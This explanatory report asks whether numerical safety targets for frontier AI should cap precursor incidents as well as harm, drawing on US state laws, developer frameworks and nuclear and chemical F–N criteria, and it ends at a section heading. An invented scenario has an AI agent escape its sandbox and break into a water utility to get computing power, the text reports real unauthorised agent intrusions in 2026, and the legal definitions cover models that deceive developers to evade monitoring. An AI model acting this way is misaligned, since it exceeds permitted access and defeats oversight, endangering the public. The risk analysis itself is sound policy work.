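# Should quantitative safety targets for frontier AI limit incidents and precursors as well as harm?

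## What a safety target is and what frontier AI developers have now

A quantitative safety target is a numerical limit on the risk that an organisation or its regulator will accept. The nuclear power and aviation industries have managed risk for decades, often with such limits. Developers of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI systems, have very little experience of this. They publish rules for when to strengthen their safeguards, but those rules hardly ever contain a probability. A target for frontier AI could limit only severe harm, for example by capping the yearly probability of an event that kills a thousand people, or it could also limit the lesser events that lead up to such harm.

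The choice matters because less serious events already happen. In 2026, AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks on computers with little supervision, entered outside organisations' systems without permission, and nobody reported a death. A target that counted only deaths would have recorded nothing, and a developer could not tell from that count alone whether the danger had risen that year.

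### From a first failure to mass harm

In safety engineering, risk is the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), a paper on how developers should argue that a frontier system is safe, uses this definition. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) also use it in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, taking it from ISO/IEC Guide 51, an international guide to safety standards. They contrast it with ISO 31000, a general management standard that defines risk as any effect of uncertainty on an organisation's objectives, good or bad, which would include a delayed product launch. Safety targets use the narrower definition, based on harm.

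Severity is how bad an event's consequences are, in deaths, money or another stated unit. Frequency is how often an event occurs per unit of time or use, and it means little without its unit. If a developer's agents misbehave half as often per hour as last year but work five times as many hours, they misbehave two and a half times as often per year.

An invented example illustrates the remaining terms. A developer tests an agent in a sandbox, a sealed-off computer environment, but an engineer leaves a network connection open by mistake. The agent finds the connection and escapes onto the internet. Looking for more computing power to finish its task, it breaks into the network of a city's water company. From there it disrupts the controls of a treatment plant, and many people in the city die from contaminated water.

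An incident is an unwanted event that has happened, whether or not it caused harm. The agent's escape is an incident even if somebody cuts the connection a minute later. A precursor is an event or condition that is a step on a known path to severe harm but stops short of it. The escape and the break-in are precursors, and so is the open connection, a condition that may exist for months before any agent finds it. A near miss is an incident that did no harm but would have done so if circumstances had been slightly different. It would be a near miss if the agent reached the plant's controls and did no harm only because an operator happened to be looking at the screen.

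These terms overlap, and a single event can fit all of them. The useful difference is timing. People judge an event to be a near miss afterwards, by imagining how it might have gone. They can define a precursor in advance, from what they know of the path to disaster, and so can set a limit on it before anything has happened. This works only for paths that someone has already thought of.

A harm target limits the probability or frequency of harm of a stated severity. It might allow at most one chance in 10,000 per year of an event that kills more than 1,000 people. A precursor limit is a stated maximum for how often a defined precursor may occur, such as one break-in to an outside system per million hours of agent work. Both figures are made up, and no developer has proposed them. The two kinds of limit are connected by the escalation probability, which is the probability that a precursor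 leads to the severe harm. The higher it is, the fewer break-ins a developer can have and still meet a given harm target.

The line between precursor and harm also depends on the unit of severity. The break-in kills nobody, so it is only a precursor if severity is measured in deaths. But the water company must pay people to clean up its network and may lose data, so the break-in already counts as harm when severity is measured in dollars, with a low enough threshold.

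### Severity definitions, risk targets and capability thresholds

Writers in this field use the word "threshold" for different things, which causes much confusion. A severity definition sets which events are bad enough to count, such as those that cause more than fifty deaths. A risk target adds a limit on how probable or frequent such events may be, and it usually takes the form of a harm target. A capability threshold is a level of model ability at which a developer commits to stronger safeguards, such as the ability to guide a novice through making a biological weapon. It describes what a model can do under test, but how often the model's use will hurt anyone also depends on who uses it and how well the safeguards work.

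Two American states have written severity definitions into law. California enacted its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) in September 2025. The text, as archived in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a frontier model will materially contribute to death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must arise from a single incident in which the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; acts without meaningful human oversight to carry out a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human committed it; or evades the control of its developer or user.

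This definition comes closest to stating a probability in the phrase "foreseeable and material", but it gives no number. A court might accept one chance in a hundred a year as enough to meet it, or one in a million. The Act also requires a developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish a framework that describes, among other things, the thresholds it uses to judge whether a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk. Each company chooses its own capability thresholds. The legislature fixed how severe the harm must be but did not set an acceptable frequency for any kind of event.

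The definitions in New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, set out in the New York State Senate's *Section 1420 Definitions* (2026), repeat California's almost word for word, including the thresholds of fifty people and a billion dollars. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* describes the amendments made to align the two laws. The definitions take effect on 1 January 2027. The amending bill, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, also leaves the capability thresholds to the developer. It excludes falls in share value, which could otherwise count as catastrophic damage.

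Both laws also define a second term, "critical safety incident", which comes closer to covering precursors. Three of the definition's four branches require harm to have already occurred: theft of or tampering with a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) that results in death or bodily injury, loss of control that causes death or bodily injury, and harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized. The fourth requires no harm and covers a model that deceives its own developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. On a plain reading, an agent that breaks into another company's servers falls outside all four branches if it injures nobody, does less than a billion dollars of damage and does not deceive its developer. Developers must report critical safety incidents, but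 neither law limits how many they may have.

Moses (2026) noted in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*, a forum post of 17 November, that no California law sets a substantive standard that a frontier model must meet before release. The next day, the state published recommendations for legislation that include safety and security standards, Varona (2026) reported in *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework*. Congress could, however, narrow what states may do. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) describes a pending federal bill, the FRONTIER Act, that would bar new state obligations on developers in risk transparency, auditing and incident reporting, though one of the bill's two sponsors now wants stricter state laws to survive.

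### How developers set their thresholds

Because the law doesn't set an acceptable level of risk, any numerical targets would have to come from the companies. Since 2023 several developers have published frontier safety frameworks, which set out how they will evaluate, monitor and control their most advanced models. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), most cover weapons of mass destruction, advanced cyber capabilities and advanced autonomous behaviour, but they define risk tiers and thresholds differently and leave different buffers between test results and thresholds.

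Frontier AI developers usually rely on if-then rules. The clearest case is Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which dates from September 2023. As GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains, the policy originally defined capability levels and paired each with the mitigations that Anthropic thought would keep catastrophic risk acceptable. If a model was about to reach the next level and the mitigations were not ready, Anthropic would pause. "Acceptable" served as the risk target, but the policy did not put a number on it. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, arguing that the total risk depends on what all frontier developers do. The new version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), has chapters on a safety roadmap and on risk reports with external review.

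Some capability thresholds contain numbers. OpenAI's threshold for AI self-improvement is a jump as large as the one between its models o1 and o3, achieved in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024 and sustained for several months. A developer could in principle check this. But the threshold measures the speed of research, and estimating a probability of harm from it would require a model of how faster research leads to harm.

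Other developers start from outcomes. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), a comparison of AI companies' safety practices, credited Meta with the only outcome-based thresholds in the field and xAI with quantitative ones, but faulted xAI for not specifying what happens when a model crosses them. One of Meta's outcomes is the fully automated compromise of a well-defended corporate network. That outcome doesn't require any deaths, which shows that a developer can define severity in units much closer to the incidents of 2026 than a death toll is.

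The table sets the legal definitions beside those in four companies' frameworks, as they stood in 2025.

| Text | Severity | Acceptable probability or frequency |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 and RAISE Act | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in property damage, in one incident | None |
| OpenAI | Thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage | None |
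| xAI | More than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage, from weapons of mass destruction or cyberterrorism against critical infrastructure | None |
| Meta | Outcomes in words, such as widespread economic damage through large-scale fraud | None |
| Google DeepMind | "Severe harm", without a definition | None |

OpenAI's dollar figure for severity is more than a hundred times the one in the statutes, so combining the same probability with each would produce two very different targets. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) describes companies' thresholds as fragmented, ad hoc and backed by limited justification.

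Many frameworks count a danger only if the new model "uniquely" enables it, as *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) points out, and they measure this against existing AI models instead of against what people could do without AI. A model can therefore pass if it is only slightly more dangerous than earlier ones, and over many releases the danger could grow substantially without any company crossing its own threshold. An absolute harm target would not drift in this way, because its reference point doesn't depend on what competitors release. The same paper also criticizes developers for often leaving unclear whether a threshold assumes a novice or an expert attacker.

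### The assessment of twelve developers

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) provides the most detailed evidence on this. Researchers from the non-profit SaferAI scored the frameworks of the twelve companies that had published one after the 2024 AI Seoul Summit. They used 65 weighted criteria in four equally weighted groups: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them and governing the process. Scores on each criterion ranged from 0%, for no mention, to 100%. One researcher first scored three of the groups, a second scored governance, and two others checked all the scores for consistency. Firm commitments scored higher than phrases like "we may consider".

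Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54%.

Every developer scored below 25% on risk tolerance, the assessors' name for the maximum risk a company will accept. Meta scored 22%, OpenAI 16% and xAI 13%; the other nine scored below 10%. The companies did better at saying what a catastrophe is than at saying how probable a catastrophe they would accept. Eight of the twelve scored at least 25% for describing in words what they want to prevent, and Meta scored 75%. None scored more than 10% for stating a tolerance as severity together with probability, and almost all scored zero for explaining how they had arrived at a tolerance.

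The scores for day-to-day measurement are hardly better. The assessment covers key risk indicators, which are measurable signals with set thresholds that stand in for risks nobody can measure directly. Eight of the twelve companies scored 10% or less on giving such thresholds as numbers. None scored above 10% on numerical standards for safeguards against misuse. As an example of such a standard, the assessors give a rule that fewer than 1% of jailbreaks (attempts to talk a model out of its restrictions) may succeed. None of the company thresholds they quote limits how often an incident or precursor may occur in real use.

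The assessors read only the frameworks, and a company may do more or less than it writes down. They could check whether a commitment exists but not how good it is. Their criteria, which they call aspirational, come from an earlier proposal by Siméon Campos and others. Campos is also one of the assessors, and SaferAI had helped G42, one of the twelve companies, write its framework. Most importantly, the criteria assume that a developer should state a probability. Someone who thinks no honest probability is available will see a score near zero as candour. None of this changes the finding that the numbers are absent, which anyone can check against the quotations.

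The frameworks have also changed since that assessment. The assessors scored version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, which the company has since replaced. The *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), a later review by a different body, the Future of Life Institute, found fuller frameworks at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI but judged that even these sometimes lack quantitative thresholds. It advised Anthropic to replace its qualitative thresholds with quantitative ones tied to risk.

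People disagree about what those numbers should limit. Some think a target should limit only harm, because harm is what the public wants to avoid and developers should be free to choose how they prevent it. Others want separate limits on precursors as well, because severe harm is too rare for anyone to tell in time from counting it whether a developer is meeting its target. Sceptics reply that neither kind of limit is ready for use, because nobody can yet estimate the probabilities or count the events well enough to hold a developer to either.

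## How frequency and severity combine in a target

The simplest way to combine frequency and severity is to multiply them. If a kind of accident happens on average once in 50 years and kills 100 people each time, it kills an average of two people a year. The expected harm of an activity is the sum of these products over all the accidents it could cause. A target might then be "no more than one expected death a year". Such a target gives every life the same weight and allows very different dangers to be compared on one scale.

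The average also doesn't distinguish frequent small accidents from rare disasters. Suppose a quarry loses one worker every year, while a chemical plant has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of an explosion that kills 1,000 neighbours. Both average one death a year, so a target for expected harm treats them as equal. But after ten years the quarry has recorded ten deaths, and anyone can see whether the number is falling. The chemical plant has a 99% chance of no explosion in that time. If its managers let safety decline until an explosion was ten times as likely, the chance of a decade without one would still be about 90%.

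An explosion on that scale can also empty a town and overwhelm its hospitals, which a count of deaths leaves out. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, takes this into account. Its guidance on major chemical sites, *COMAH Safety Reports*, quotes HSE's own legal advice that decisions on whether a safety measure is worth its cost should reflect the prospect of "large numbers of people being killed in one go".

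A limit on each person's risk doesn't solve the problem either. HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*, the regulator's 2001 account of how it makes decisions, gives 1 in 10,000 a year as the highest risk of death that an industry may impose on a member of the public, and describes 1 in a million a year as very low. These figures protect individuals, such as someone who lives beside a plant, but HSE noted that a low average risk to each individual can still add up to an unacceptable total across a population. Frontier AI could expose nearly everyone, and a risk of 1 in a million a year across eight billion people comes to an average of 8,000 deaths a year. The same figure would also permit an event that killed eight million people once in a thousand years.

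### The F–N criterion

To deal with large accidents separately, safety regulators use an F–N criterion. This is a line that sets the highest acceptable frequency F of events killing N or more people:

F = k/N^a

The constant k sets how strict the criterion is overall, and the exponent a sets how fast the permitted frequency falls as the number of deaths rises. On a chart where both axes go up in powers of ten, the criterion is a straight line that slopes downwards, and a larger value of a makes it steeper. An analyst plots a site's estimated risks as a curve on the same chart. The site meets the criterion if its curve stays on or below the line at every number of deaths.

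If a line allows events with 10 or more deaths at a frequency of 1 in 100,000 a year, k must be 1 in 10,000 when a = 1 and 1 in 1,000 when a = 2. The two lines meet at 10 deaths and diverge quickly at higher death tolls.

| Deaths in one event | Highest frequency with a = 1 | Highest frequency with a = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 or more | 1 in 100,000 a year | 1 in 100,000 a year |
| 100 or more | 1 in 1 million a year | 1 in 10 million a year |
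| 1,000 or more | 1 in 10 million a year | 1 in 1 billion a year |

With a = 1, frequency multiplied by deaths is the same everywhere on the line, as the engineer Høj points out in *F-N Criterion lines*. An accident that kills 1,000 people may happen a hundredth as often as one that kills 10, so each contributes equally to expected harm. With a = 2, the larger accident may happen only a ten-thousandth as often, so it can contribute only a hundredth as much expected harm as the smaller one. Engineers call this extra strictness scale aversion.

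F covers events with N *or more* deaths, so the allowance in each row of the table includes the allowances for larger accidents. A site that used its whole 10-death allowance on accidents that killed exactly 10 people would have none left for larger ones.

### The British and Dutch criteria

Britain's official criterion is a single combination of frequency and severity. In 2001, HSE proposed that the risk of a single accident killing 50 or more people should count as intolerable if its estimated frequency is above 1 in 5,000 a year. The figure comes from Canvey Island, the site of a cluster of industrial installations on the Thames. Parliament discussed reports on the danger to residents, and ministers judged the risk, after improvements, to be just tolerable. The criterion is therefore based on a political judgement about one place, which HSE then applied to others. HSE warned that it applies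 directly only to major industrial installations and might not be valid for a burst dam or a crush in a sports stadium. Applying it to frontier AI would stretch it much further than either of those uses.

To judge accidents of other sizes, inspectors need a slope as well as a single point. HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH* ("ALARP" means "as low as reasonably practicable"), which the regulator has since withdrawn, assumed a = 1. That gives k = 50/5,000 = 0.01, so the limit for 1,000 deaths is 1 in 100,000 a year.

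The Dutch government chose the steeper slope. Its decree on the risk to people living near hazardous sites, *Besluit externe veiligheid inrichtingen* (Staatsblad, 2004), gives the values in the a = 2 column above. These are 100 times stricter than the extended British line at 10 deaths and 10,000 times stricter at 1,000 deaths. A later decree on the transport of dangerous goods (Staatsblad, 2013) kept the slope but allowed ten times the frequency, or 1 in 10,000 a year for 10 deaths and 1 in a million a year for 100 deaths.

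These numbers exaggerate the difference between the countries, because the two criteria serve different purposes. The British point marks where a risk becomes intolerable. Below it, a company must still reduce the risk until the cost of doing more is grossly disproportionate to the benefit, and the withdrawn guidance placed the region of broadly acceptable risk about a hundred times lower. A Dutch authority licensing a site had to calculate the risk to groups of people, compare it with the Dutch values and explain its decision, but it could depart from the values if it gave reasons, according to Omgevingsweb, a Dutch site on environmental law. Only the limit on the risk at a fixed place was binding. It was 1 in a million a year for homes, schools and hospitals near a new site.

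Britain did not apply its criterion strictly either. In the withdrawn guidance, HSE stated that its policy was not to enforce reductions in purely societal risks, meaning risks of many deaths at once where no individual's risk was too high. The Netherlands has since gone further. Its new Environment Act replaces the group-risk test with "attention areas" around a site for fire, explosion and toxic cloud, according to *Impact van de Omgevingswet op externe veiligheid* from NIPV, the country's public safety institute. At least one province still wants the old values and is writing them into its own policy rules, according to Provincie Zuid-Holland's *Een overzicht van de veranderingen tussen de huidige en toekomstige beleidsregels*. Whoever sets an AI target would similarly have to decide what happens when a developer exceeds it.

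It would also need to specify which deaths count. The Dutch figures cover only deaths that follow directly from the accident, in practice within two or three weeks. They leave out injuries, property damage and, in most calculations, people travelling past on the road. The government acknowledged in the Staatsblad that the result could understate the number of victims.

### The objection to a steep slope

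The main objection to building aversion to large accidents into the slope is that it can lead to more deaths. For example, one plant design might have an accident that kills 10 people, with a frequency of 9 in a million a year, and another might have an accident that kills 100, with a frequency of 2 in 10 million a year. Under the a = 2 line from the table, the first design passes and the second fails, even though the second would kill fewer than a quarter as many people on average. With a = 1, both would pass.

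*What Is Wrong with Criterion FN‐Lines for Judging the Tolerability of Risk?* (Evans and Verlander, 1997) argues that F–N criteria in general are inconsistent and can lead to unreasonable conclusions. An invented case shows how an inconsistency can arise. An inspector knows that a company has installed one of two designs but can't find out which, and thinks each equally likely. One design would have 10-death accidents at a rate of 1.5 in 100,000 a year, and the other would have 100-death accidents at 1.5 in 10 million a year. Each exceeds the a = 2 line by half. The inspector's best estimate for the site is the average of the two, roughly 0.75 in 100,000 for 10 deaths and 0.75 in 10 million for 100 deaths. This is below the line everywhere, so the site passes even though either design would fail. A flatter line has the same fault, because the fault comes from checking each number of deaths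 separately.

Evans and Verlander prefer a rule that minimises expected disutility, the average harm from accidents. HSE later took a similar view, telling its inspectors in the withdrawn guidance that research had questioned explicit scale aversion and that they should rely on the expected number of deaths instead.

*Societal risk criteria*, by the safety consultancy TÜV Rheinland, notes that a steep slope favours designs with less potential for large accidents. The public can reasonably accept somewhat more deaths in total to avoid a disaster if the disaster would also do damage that isn't counted as deaths. This argument has some force for frontier AI, because a catastrophe that crippled governments or power grids could go on killing people long after the event. But the exponent is a crude way to express it. A regulator could instead state how much worse it thinks a disaster is, for instance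 by counting 1,000 deaths in one event as 3,000, and then use expected harm. That would let people debate the figure openly, whereas few would notice what they had agreed to by choosing an exponent of a = 2.

The slope matters even more at the severities that people fear from AI. Extending the lines in the table to a million deaths gives a limit of 1 in 10 billion a year with a = 1 and 1 in a million billion a year with a = 2. No record of AI use could show that a developer met either limit.

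### From precursors to harm

An F–N line still limits only harm, whatever its slope. The connection to lesser events runs through the escalation probability:

harm frequency = precursor frequency × escalation probability

If a developer's agents break into outside networks twice a year, and 1 break-in in 10,000 leads to a disaster, the disaster has a frequency of 1 in 5,000 a year. If there are several paths to disaster, their contributions add up:

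harm frequency = f₁p₁ + f₂p₂ + f₃p₃ + …

Here each f is the frequency of the precursor on one path and each p is its escalation probability.

For a single path to harm, if H is the yearly harm limit and p is the probability that a precursor leads to harm, a developer that meets the limit can have at most H/p precursors a year. The harm limit therefore already implies a limit on precursors, and a separate precursor limit is stricter only if it is below H/p.

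Suppose H is 1 in 10,000 a year for an event that kills more than 1,000 people, and p is also 1 in 10,000. H/p is then one break-in a year. The figures in this example are illustrative, not estimates for any real system.

A precursor limit of 0.1 a year, or one break-in per decade, is tighter than the harm target requires. A developer that just met it would have a harm frequency of 1 in 100,000 a year, a tenth of what the harm target allows. A limit of 10 a year is looser than the harm target. A developer with 10 break-ins a year would have a harm frequency of 1 in 1,000 a year, ten times too high, and would have to cut break-ins to one a year to meet the harm target. The precursor limit would therefore add nothing, but only as long as the figure for p is right.

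The number of incidents a harm target allows depends on which step is counted. In the earlier example of the water company, an agent escaped from its sandbox and then broke into the company's network. If 1 escape in 100 leads to a break-in, the probability that an escape ends in disaster is 1 in a million, and the same harm target allows 100 escapes a year. A regulator could limit escapes, break-ins or both, but must not add their risks together, because that would count the same disasters twice.

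A break-in limit of H/p also allows break-ins alone to use up the whole harm limit. If break-ins contribute half of H, and thefts of model weights and help with biological weapons contribute a tenth each, three tenths are left for paths that nobody has thought of. The break-in limit must then be half of H/p, or one every two years. A harm target also covers the unknown paths, which no precursor limit can, but nobody can calculate how much those paths contribute.

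### How the pair divides the work

A developer can meet H by preventing precursors or by stopping them from escalating. One break-in a year with an escalation probability of 1 in 10,000 gives the same rate of harm as ten a year with 1 in 100,000, or one a decade with 1 in 1,000. A harm target alone leaves that choice to the developer, who could let agents break out often and rely on the water company's operators to stop them.

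Adding a precursor limit narrows the choice. With H at 1 in 10,000 and a limit of 0.1 break-ins a year, a developer must achieve at least some of its safety by preventing break-ins. If it is at the limit, its escalation probability can be up to 1 in 1,000. If the limit is 10 break-ins a year, a developer at the limit must reduce that probability to 1 in 100,000, so it must rely mostly on measures that stop a break-in from getting worse.

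Behrens and Özcan's *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds* gives two American limits for nuclear plants. The core damage frequency, which counts accidents that severely damage the fuel, must be below 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year, and the frequency of large radioactive releases must be below 1 in a million per reactor-year. At those limits, no more than 1 in 100 core damage accidents may lead to a large release.

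Meeting both targets still doesn't guarantee two working lines of defence. A developer with one break-in in a hundred years and an escalation probability of 1 in 100 could meet both while having almost nothing to stop a break-in once it had begun. A regulator that wants protection at both stages has to limit the escalation probability too.

Any of these limits needs an event that people can recognise and count. Behrens and Özcan found that AI risk management mostly relies on watching for a loosely defined condition, which may or may not lead to a loosely defined response. Without a firmer definition of the condition, nobody can quantify f.

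### When the escalation probability is uncertain

So far p has been a known number. Suppose experts agree only that it lies between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 1,000. H/p then lies between 0.1 and 10 break-ins a year. The table gives the harm frequency for each combination, and any value above 1 in 10,000 exceeds the harm target.

| Break-ins a year | p = 1 in 100,000 | p = 1 in 10,000 | p = 1 in 1,000 |
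|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 1 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 10 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 |

A limit of 0.1 a year meets the harm target across the whole range, though only just at the top. A limit of 10 meets it only if the most optimistic figure is right. So a cautious regulator who doesn't know p may need the limit of 0.1, even though it looked ten times too strict when p was known.

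Using the middle value of p can also understate the expected frequency of harm. If the three values are equally likely, their average is 3.7 in 10,000, because the highest value makes up most of the sum. A developer with one break-in a year would meet the target exactly under the middle estimate, but its expected harm frequency would be nearly four times the limit. To bring that frequency down to H, it could have only about one break-in every four years.

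Escalation is more likely when a single cause can disable more than one safeguard. An escalation probability of 1 in 10,000 might come from two safeguards that each fail once in a hundred times: a monitoring system that stops the agent, and operators who notice what the monitor has missed. Multiplying the two failure rates is correct only if the safeguards fail independently. Suppose that in one break-in out of ten, the network fault that let the agent out has also cut off the monitor. Only the operators remain in those cases, so the escalation probability is 1 in 100. The average over all break-ins rises to about 11 in 10,000, eleven times the figure for independent safeguards. A developer with only 0.1 break-ins a year would then slightly exceed the harm target.

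A shared cause can also bunch precursors together. Suppose a software flaw lets ten agents break into ten networks on the same day, once in ten years. The average is still one break-in a year, and if p is unchanged, so is the expected harm. But the yearly count would be zero in most years and ten in the year of the flaw. If whatever allowed one break-in to escalate also allowed the others to, ten disasters with 100 deaths each would become one with 1,000. Expected harm is the same in both cases, but the a = 2 line in the first table is a hundred times stricter for the single large event than for each smaller one.

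The escalation probability may also change over time. A more capable model that breaks into a network could do more once inside, so a precursor limit that was strict enough for last year's model might be too loose for this year's. HSE similarly warns that analysts who use old accident records to estimate risk should question the assumption that the relationship between accidents and time stays the same, because technology changes.

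Regulators have dealt with both well-understood and poorly understood links between a condition and the harm it can cause. For standard types of hazardous site, such as small filling stations for liquefied gas, Dutch officials worked out in advance how far homes must be from the site to meet the limit on individual risk. A local authority could then read the distance from a table instead of calculating a probability. This worked because the filling stations are much alike. According to the explanatory note in the Staatsblad, it covered more than 90% of the sites concerned.

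Limits were harder to set for workplace chemicals because HSE often lacked the data to relate the amount of a substance that workers breathed in to the probability of a disease such as cancer. For substances with no identifiable safe level, it therefore set the maximum concentration in the air at the lowest level that was reasonably practicable in the jobs where exposure was hardest to control, and required employers to go lower where they reasonably could. These limits are concentrations, not probabilities, and don't match HSE's numerical limits on the risk of death.

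Break-ins by AI agents look more like the chemicals than the filling stations. A regulator could base a limit on what the most careful developers can achieve, without knowing p. But it could not then claim that developers who met the limit would also meet a harm target.

### The unit of the limit

Every limit also needs a unit, and the choice of unit can matter as much as the number. Suppose a rule allows one break-in per million hours of agent work. A developer whose agents work a million hours a year may have one break-in a year. If use grows tenfold, the same rule allows ten. If 1 in 10,000 break-ins escalates to harm, the permitted frequency of harm rises from 1 in 10,000 a year to 1 in 1,000, even though the developer is just as careful as before and has broken no rule. To keep the yearly risk constant, the permitted rate per hour would have to fall to a tenth of its original value.

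A limit per run of an agent works in the same way. Such rates are useful for judging whether a safeguard has improved, if someone can count the runs or hours reliably. But the public bears the yearly total, which a rate doesn't limit. With only a yearly cap, a developer with a hundredth of another's use could be a hundred times as careless per hour and still stay under the same cap. Using both limits would address both problems, because the rate would constrain careless small developers and the cap would constrain careful ones that grow very large.

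The years add up too. A harm frequency of 1 in 10,000 a year comes to about 1 in 200 over fifty years.

A limit on each developer lets the industry's total harm frequency grow with the number of developers. If ten developers each have a harm frequency of 1 in 10,000 a year, the industry's is 1 in 1,000. The British criterion has the same limitation. It applies to a "single major industrial activity", which HSE defines as one from which risk is assessed as a whole. Examples are all the chemical units that one company controls at one location, a cross-country pipeline, and a railway line that carries dangerous goods. A company with plants at two separate locations therefore gets the allowance twice.

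The Dutch government considered this problem but set limits only for individual sites, not for the combined risk from several. It explained in the Staatsblad that limits on combined risk were technically possible but would be hard to carry out and enforce, because neighbouring companies would have to exchange data and authorities would have much more work. It also expected the combined risk from neighbouring sites to stay within the limits for existing situations, and reported that in practice it did. An authority could still consider combined risk in a particular case.

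That reasoning suits chemical plants better than AI. An explosion at a plant in Rotterdam doesn't endanger people in Groningen, so few people live within reach of several plants. AI systems from every developer can reach the same hospitals, banks and water companies over the internet, so the risks to any one person add up across the whole industry.

There are far fewer frontier developers than hazardous sites, so an industry-wide limit would be easier to divide among them. With an industry limit of 1 in 10,000 a year and ten developers, equal shares would be 1 in 100,000 each. A regulator might instead give larger shares to developers whose models are used more. It would have to reduce everyone's share when a new company entered. It would also have to assign shares in a way that kept developers from gaining extra ones. If each model had its own share, a developer could double its total by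 releasing two models instead of one.

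## The view that targets should be stated only as harm

Every calculation so far has started from a limit on harm and worked back to the precursors. Some people think a regulator should set only the harm limit and let the developer decide how to meet it. An agent that escapes its sandbox worries people because of the harm it might do next. If a developer could show that its escaped agents almost never hurt anyone, a limit on escapes would cost money but protect almost nobody.

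A harm target also puts very different dangers on one scale. A developer may have to divide its safety budget between containing its agents and stopping people from using its models to build biological weapons. Counts of precursors don't help with that choice, because nobody knows how many jailbreaks are as bad as one break-in. If the developer estimates both dangers in expected deaths, it can spend the money where it would save the most lives. A government can use the same measure to compare the risks of AI with those of dams, chemical plants and aircraft.

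A harm target can also be cheaper to meet than a limit on incidents. Suppose a developer could halve the frequency of harm either by halving the number of break-ins, at $20 million a year, or by halving the probability that a break-in escalates, at $2 million. Under a harm target, it could choose the cheaper measure and spend some of the $18 million saved on other dangers. A strict limit on break-ins could force it to choose the more expensive one. The American nuclear industry also defended goals stated as effects on public health when its regulator faced the same choice about targets.

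### The 2024 proposal for risk thresholds

Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) set out this case in detail in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*. Their "risk thresholds" are harm targets, such as a limit on how many percentage points an AI system may add to the likelihood that cybercriminals cause a given amount of damage.

Proponents of this view also argue that if a company fixes the acceptable risk in advance, it will find it harder to decide afterwards that whatever risk it has found is acceptable. They say the company is also more likely to act on its risk estimates if a limit is attached to them. And because a harm target doesn't prescribe particular safeguards, they argue, it won't lock in measures that go out of date as AI changes, and it gives developers a reason to invent better ones.

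Koessler and colleagues are much more cautious about how to use such thresholds. Since nobody can yet estimate the risks reliably, they recommend that thresholds inform decisions but not determine them. If a model's estimated risk is above the threshold, the company might have to run further tests or notify its board or a regulator, who could have a veto, but it would not automatically have to stop.

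Proponents of this view think harm targets are mainly useful for setting capability thresholds. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a developer will accept at most a 1 in 10,000 chance a year that its model helps someone carry out a biological attack that kills more than 1,000 people. The developer maps the steps from the model's abilities to such an attack and estimates that a model able to guide a novice through the laboratory work would raise the probability to 1 in 2,000 a year. That ability becomes the capability threshold, and any model that reaches it needs safeguards that cut the risk at least fivefold. From then on the developer mostly tests for the ability, which is far easier than estimating the probability of an attack each time.

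Koessler and colleagues would still let a developer keep a capability threshold that its estimates suggest is too lax, if the developer has good reason to distrust the estimates or the capability is very beneficial. This is sensible when the estimates are poor, but it restores much of the discretion that the harm target was meant to remove.

The proposal acknowledges two further difficulties. First, a developer that must stay below a limit has an incentive to produce low estimates. The proposal suggests that regulators verify the figures, or that separate assessors each estimate one step of the path to harm. Second, it is unclear what the baseline should be for dangers that exist without AI, such as cyberattacks. The proposal would limit the absolute increase that AI causes, because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from sharks. But if the baseline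 includes competitors' models, each developer can be reckless partly because the others are.

Koessler and colleagues accept that a threshold could refer to an event such as a successful cyberattack, and note that its likelihood would usually be easier to estimate than that of the resulting harm. They concentrate on harm for simplicity, and because deciding how many such events are acceptable is even harder than deciding how much harm is. For deaths, a regulator can at least look at what other industries allow, though those limits vary widely. A survey they cite found that the acceptable frequency of an accident with 1,000 deaths ranged from 1 in a million a year to 1 in 100 billion.

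The proposal left open how to produce the estimates. SaferAI, whose researchers scored the twelve developers' frameworks, has since worked on this. An early pilot, *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025), argued that the first estimates would have to rely heavily on expert judgement because many AI risks have no precedent. In December 2025, Murray, Barrett and colleagues published a full method in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*. They cite Koessler and colleagues' thresholds as something the method's results could be compared with.

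Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, describe how a regulator might use such results. Developers would model the risks, independent experts would audit the models, and the regulator would compare the output with preset limits before certifying a system for release. All five industries they reviewed, including nuclear power and aviation, combine probabilistic estimates with fixed safety requirements that apply whatever the estimated probability, and Touzet and colleagues think AI needs both.

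### How SaferAI estimates harm

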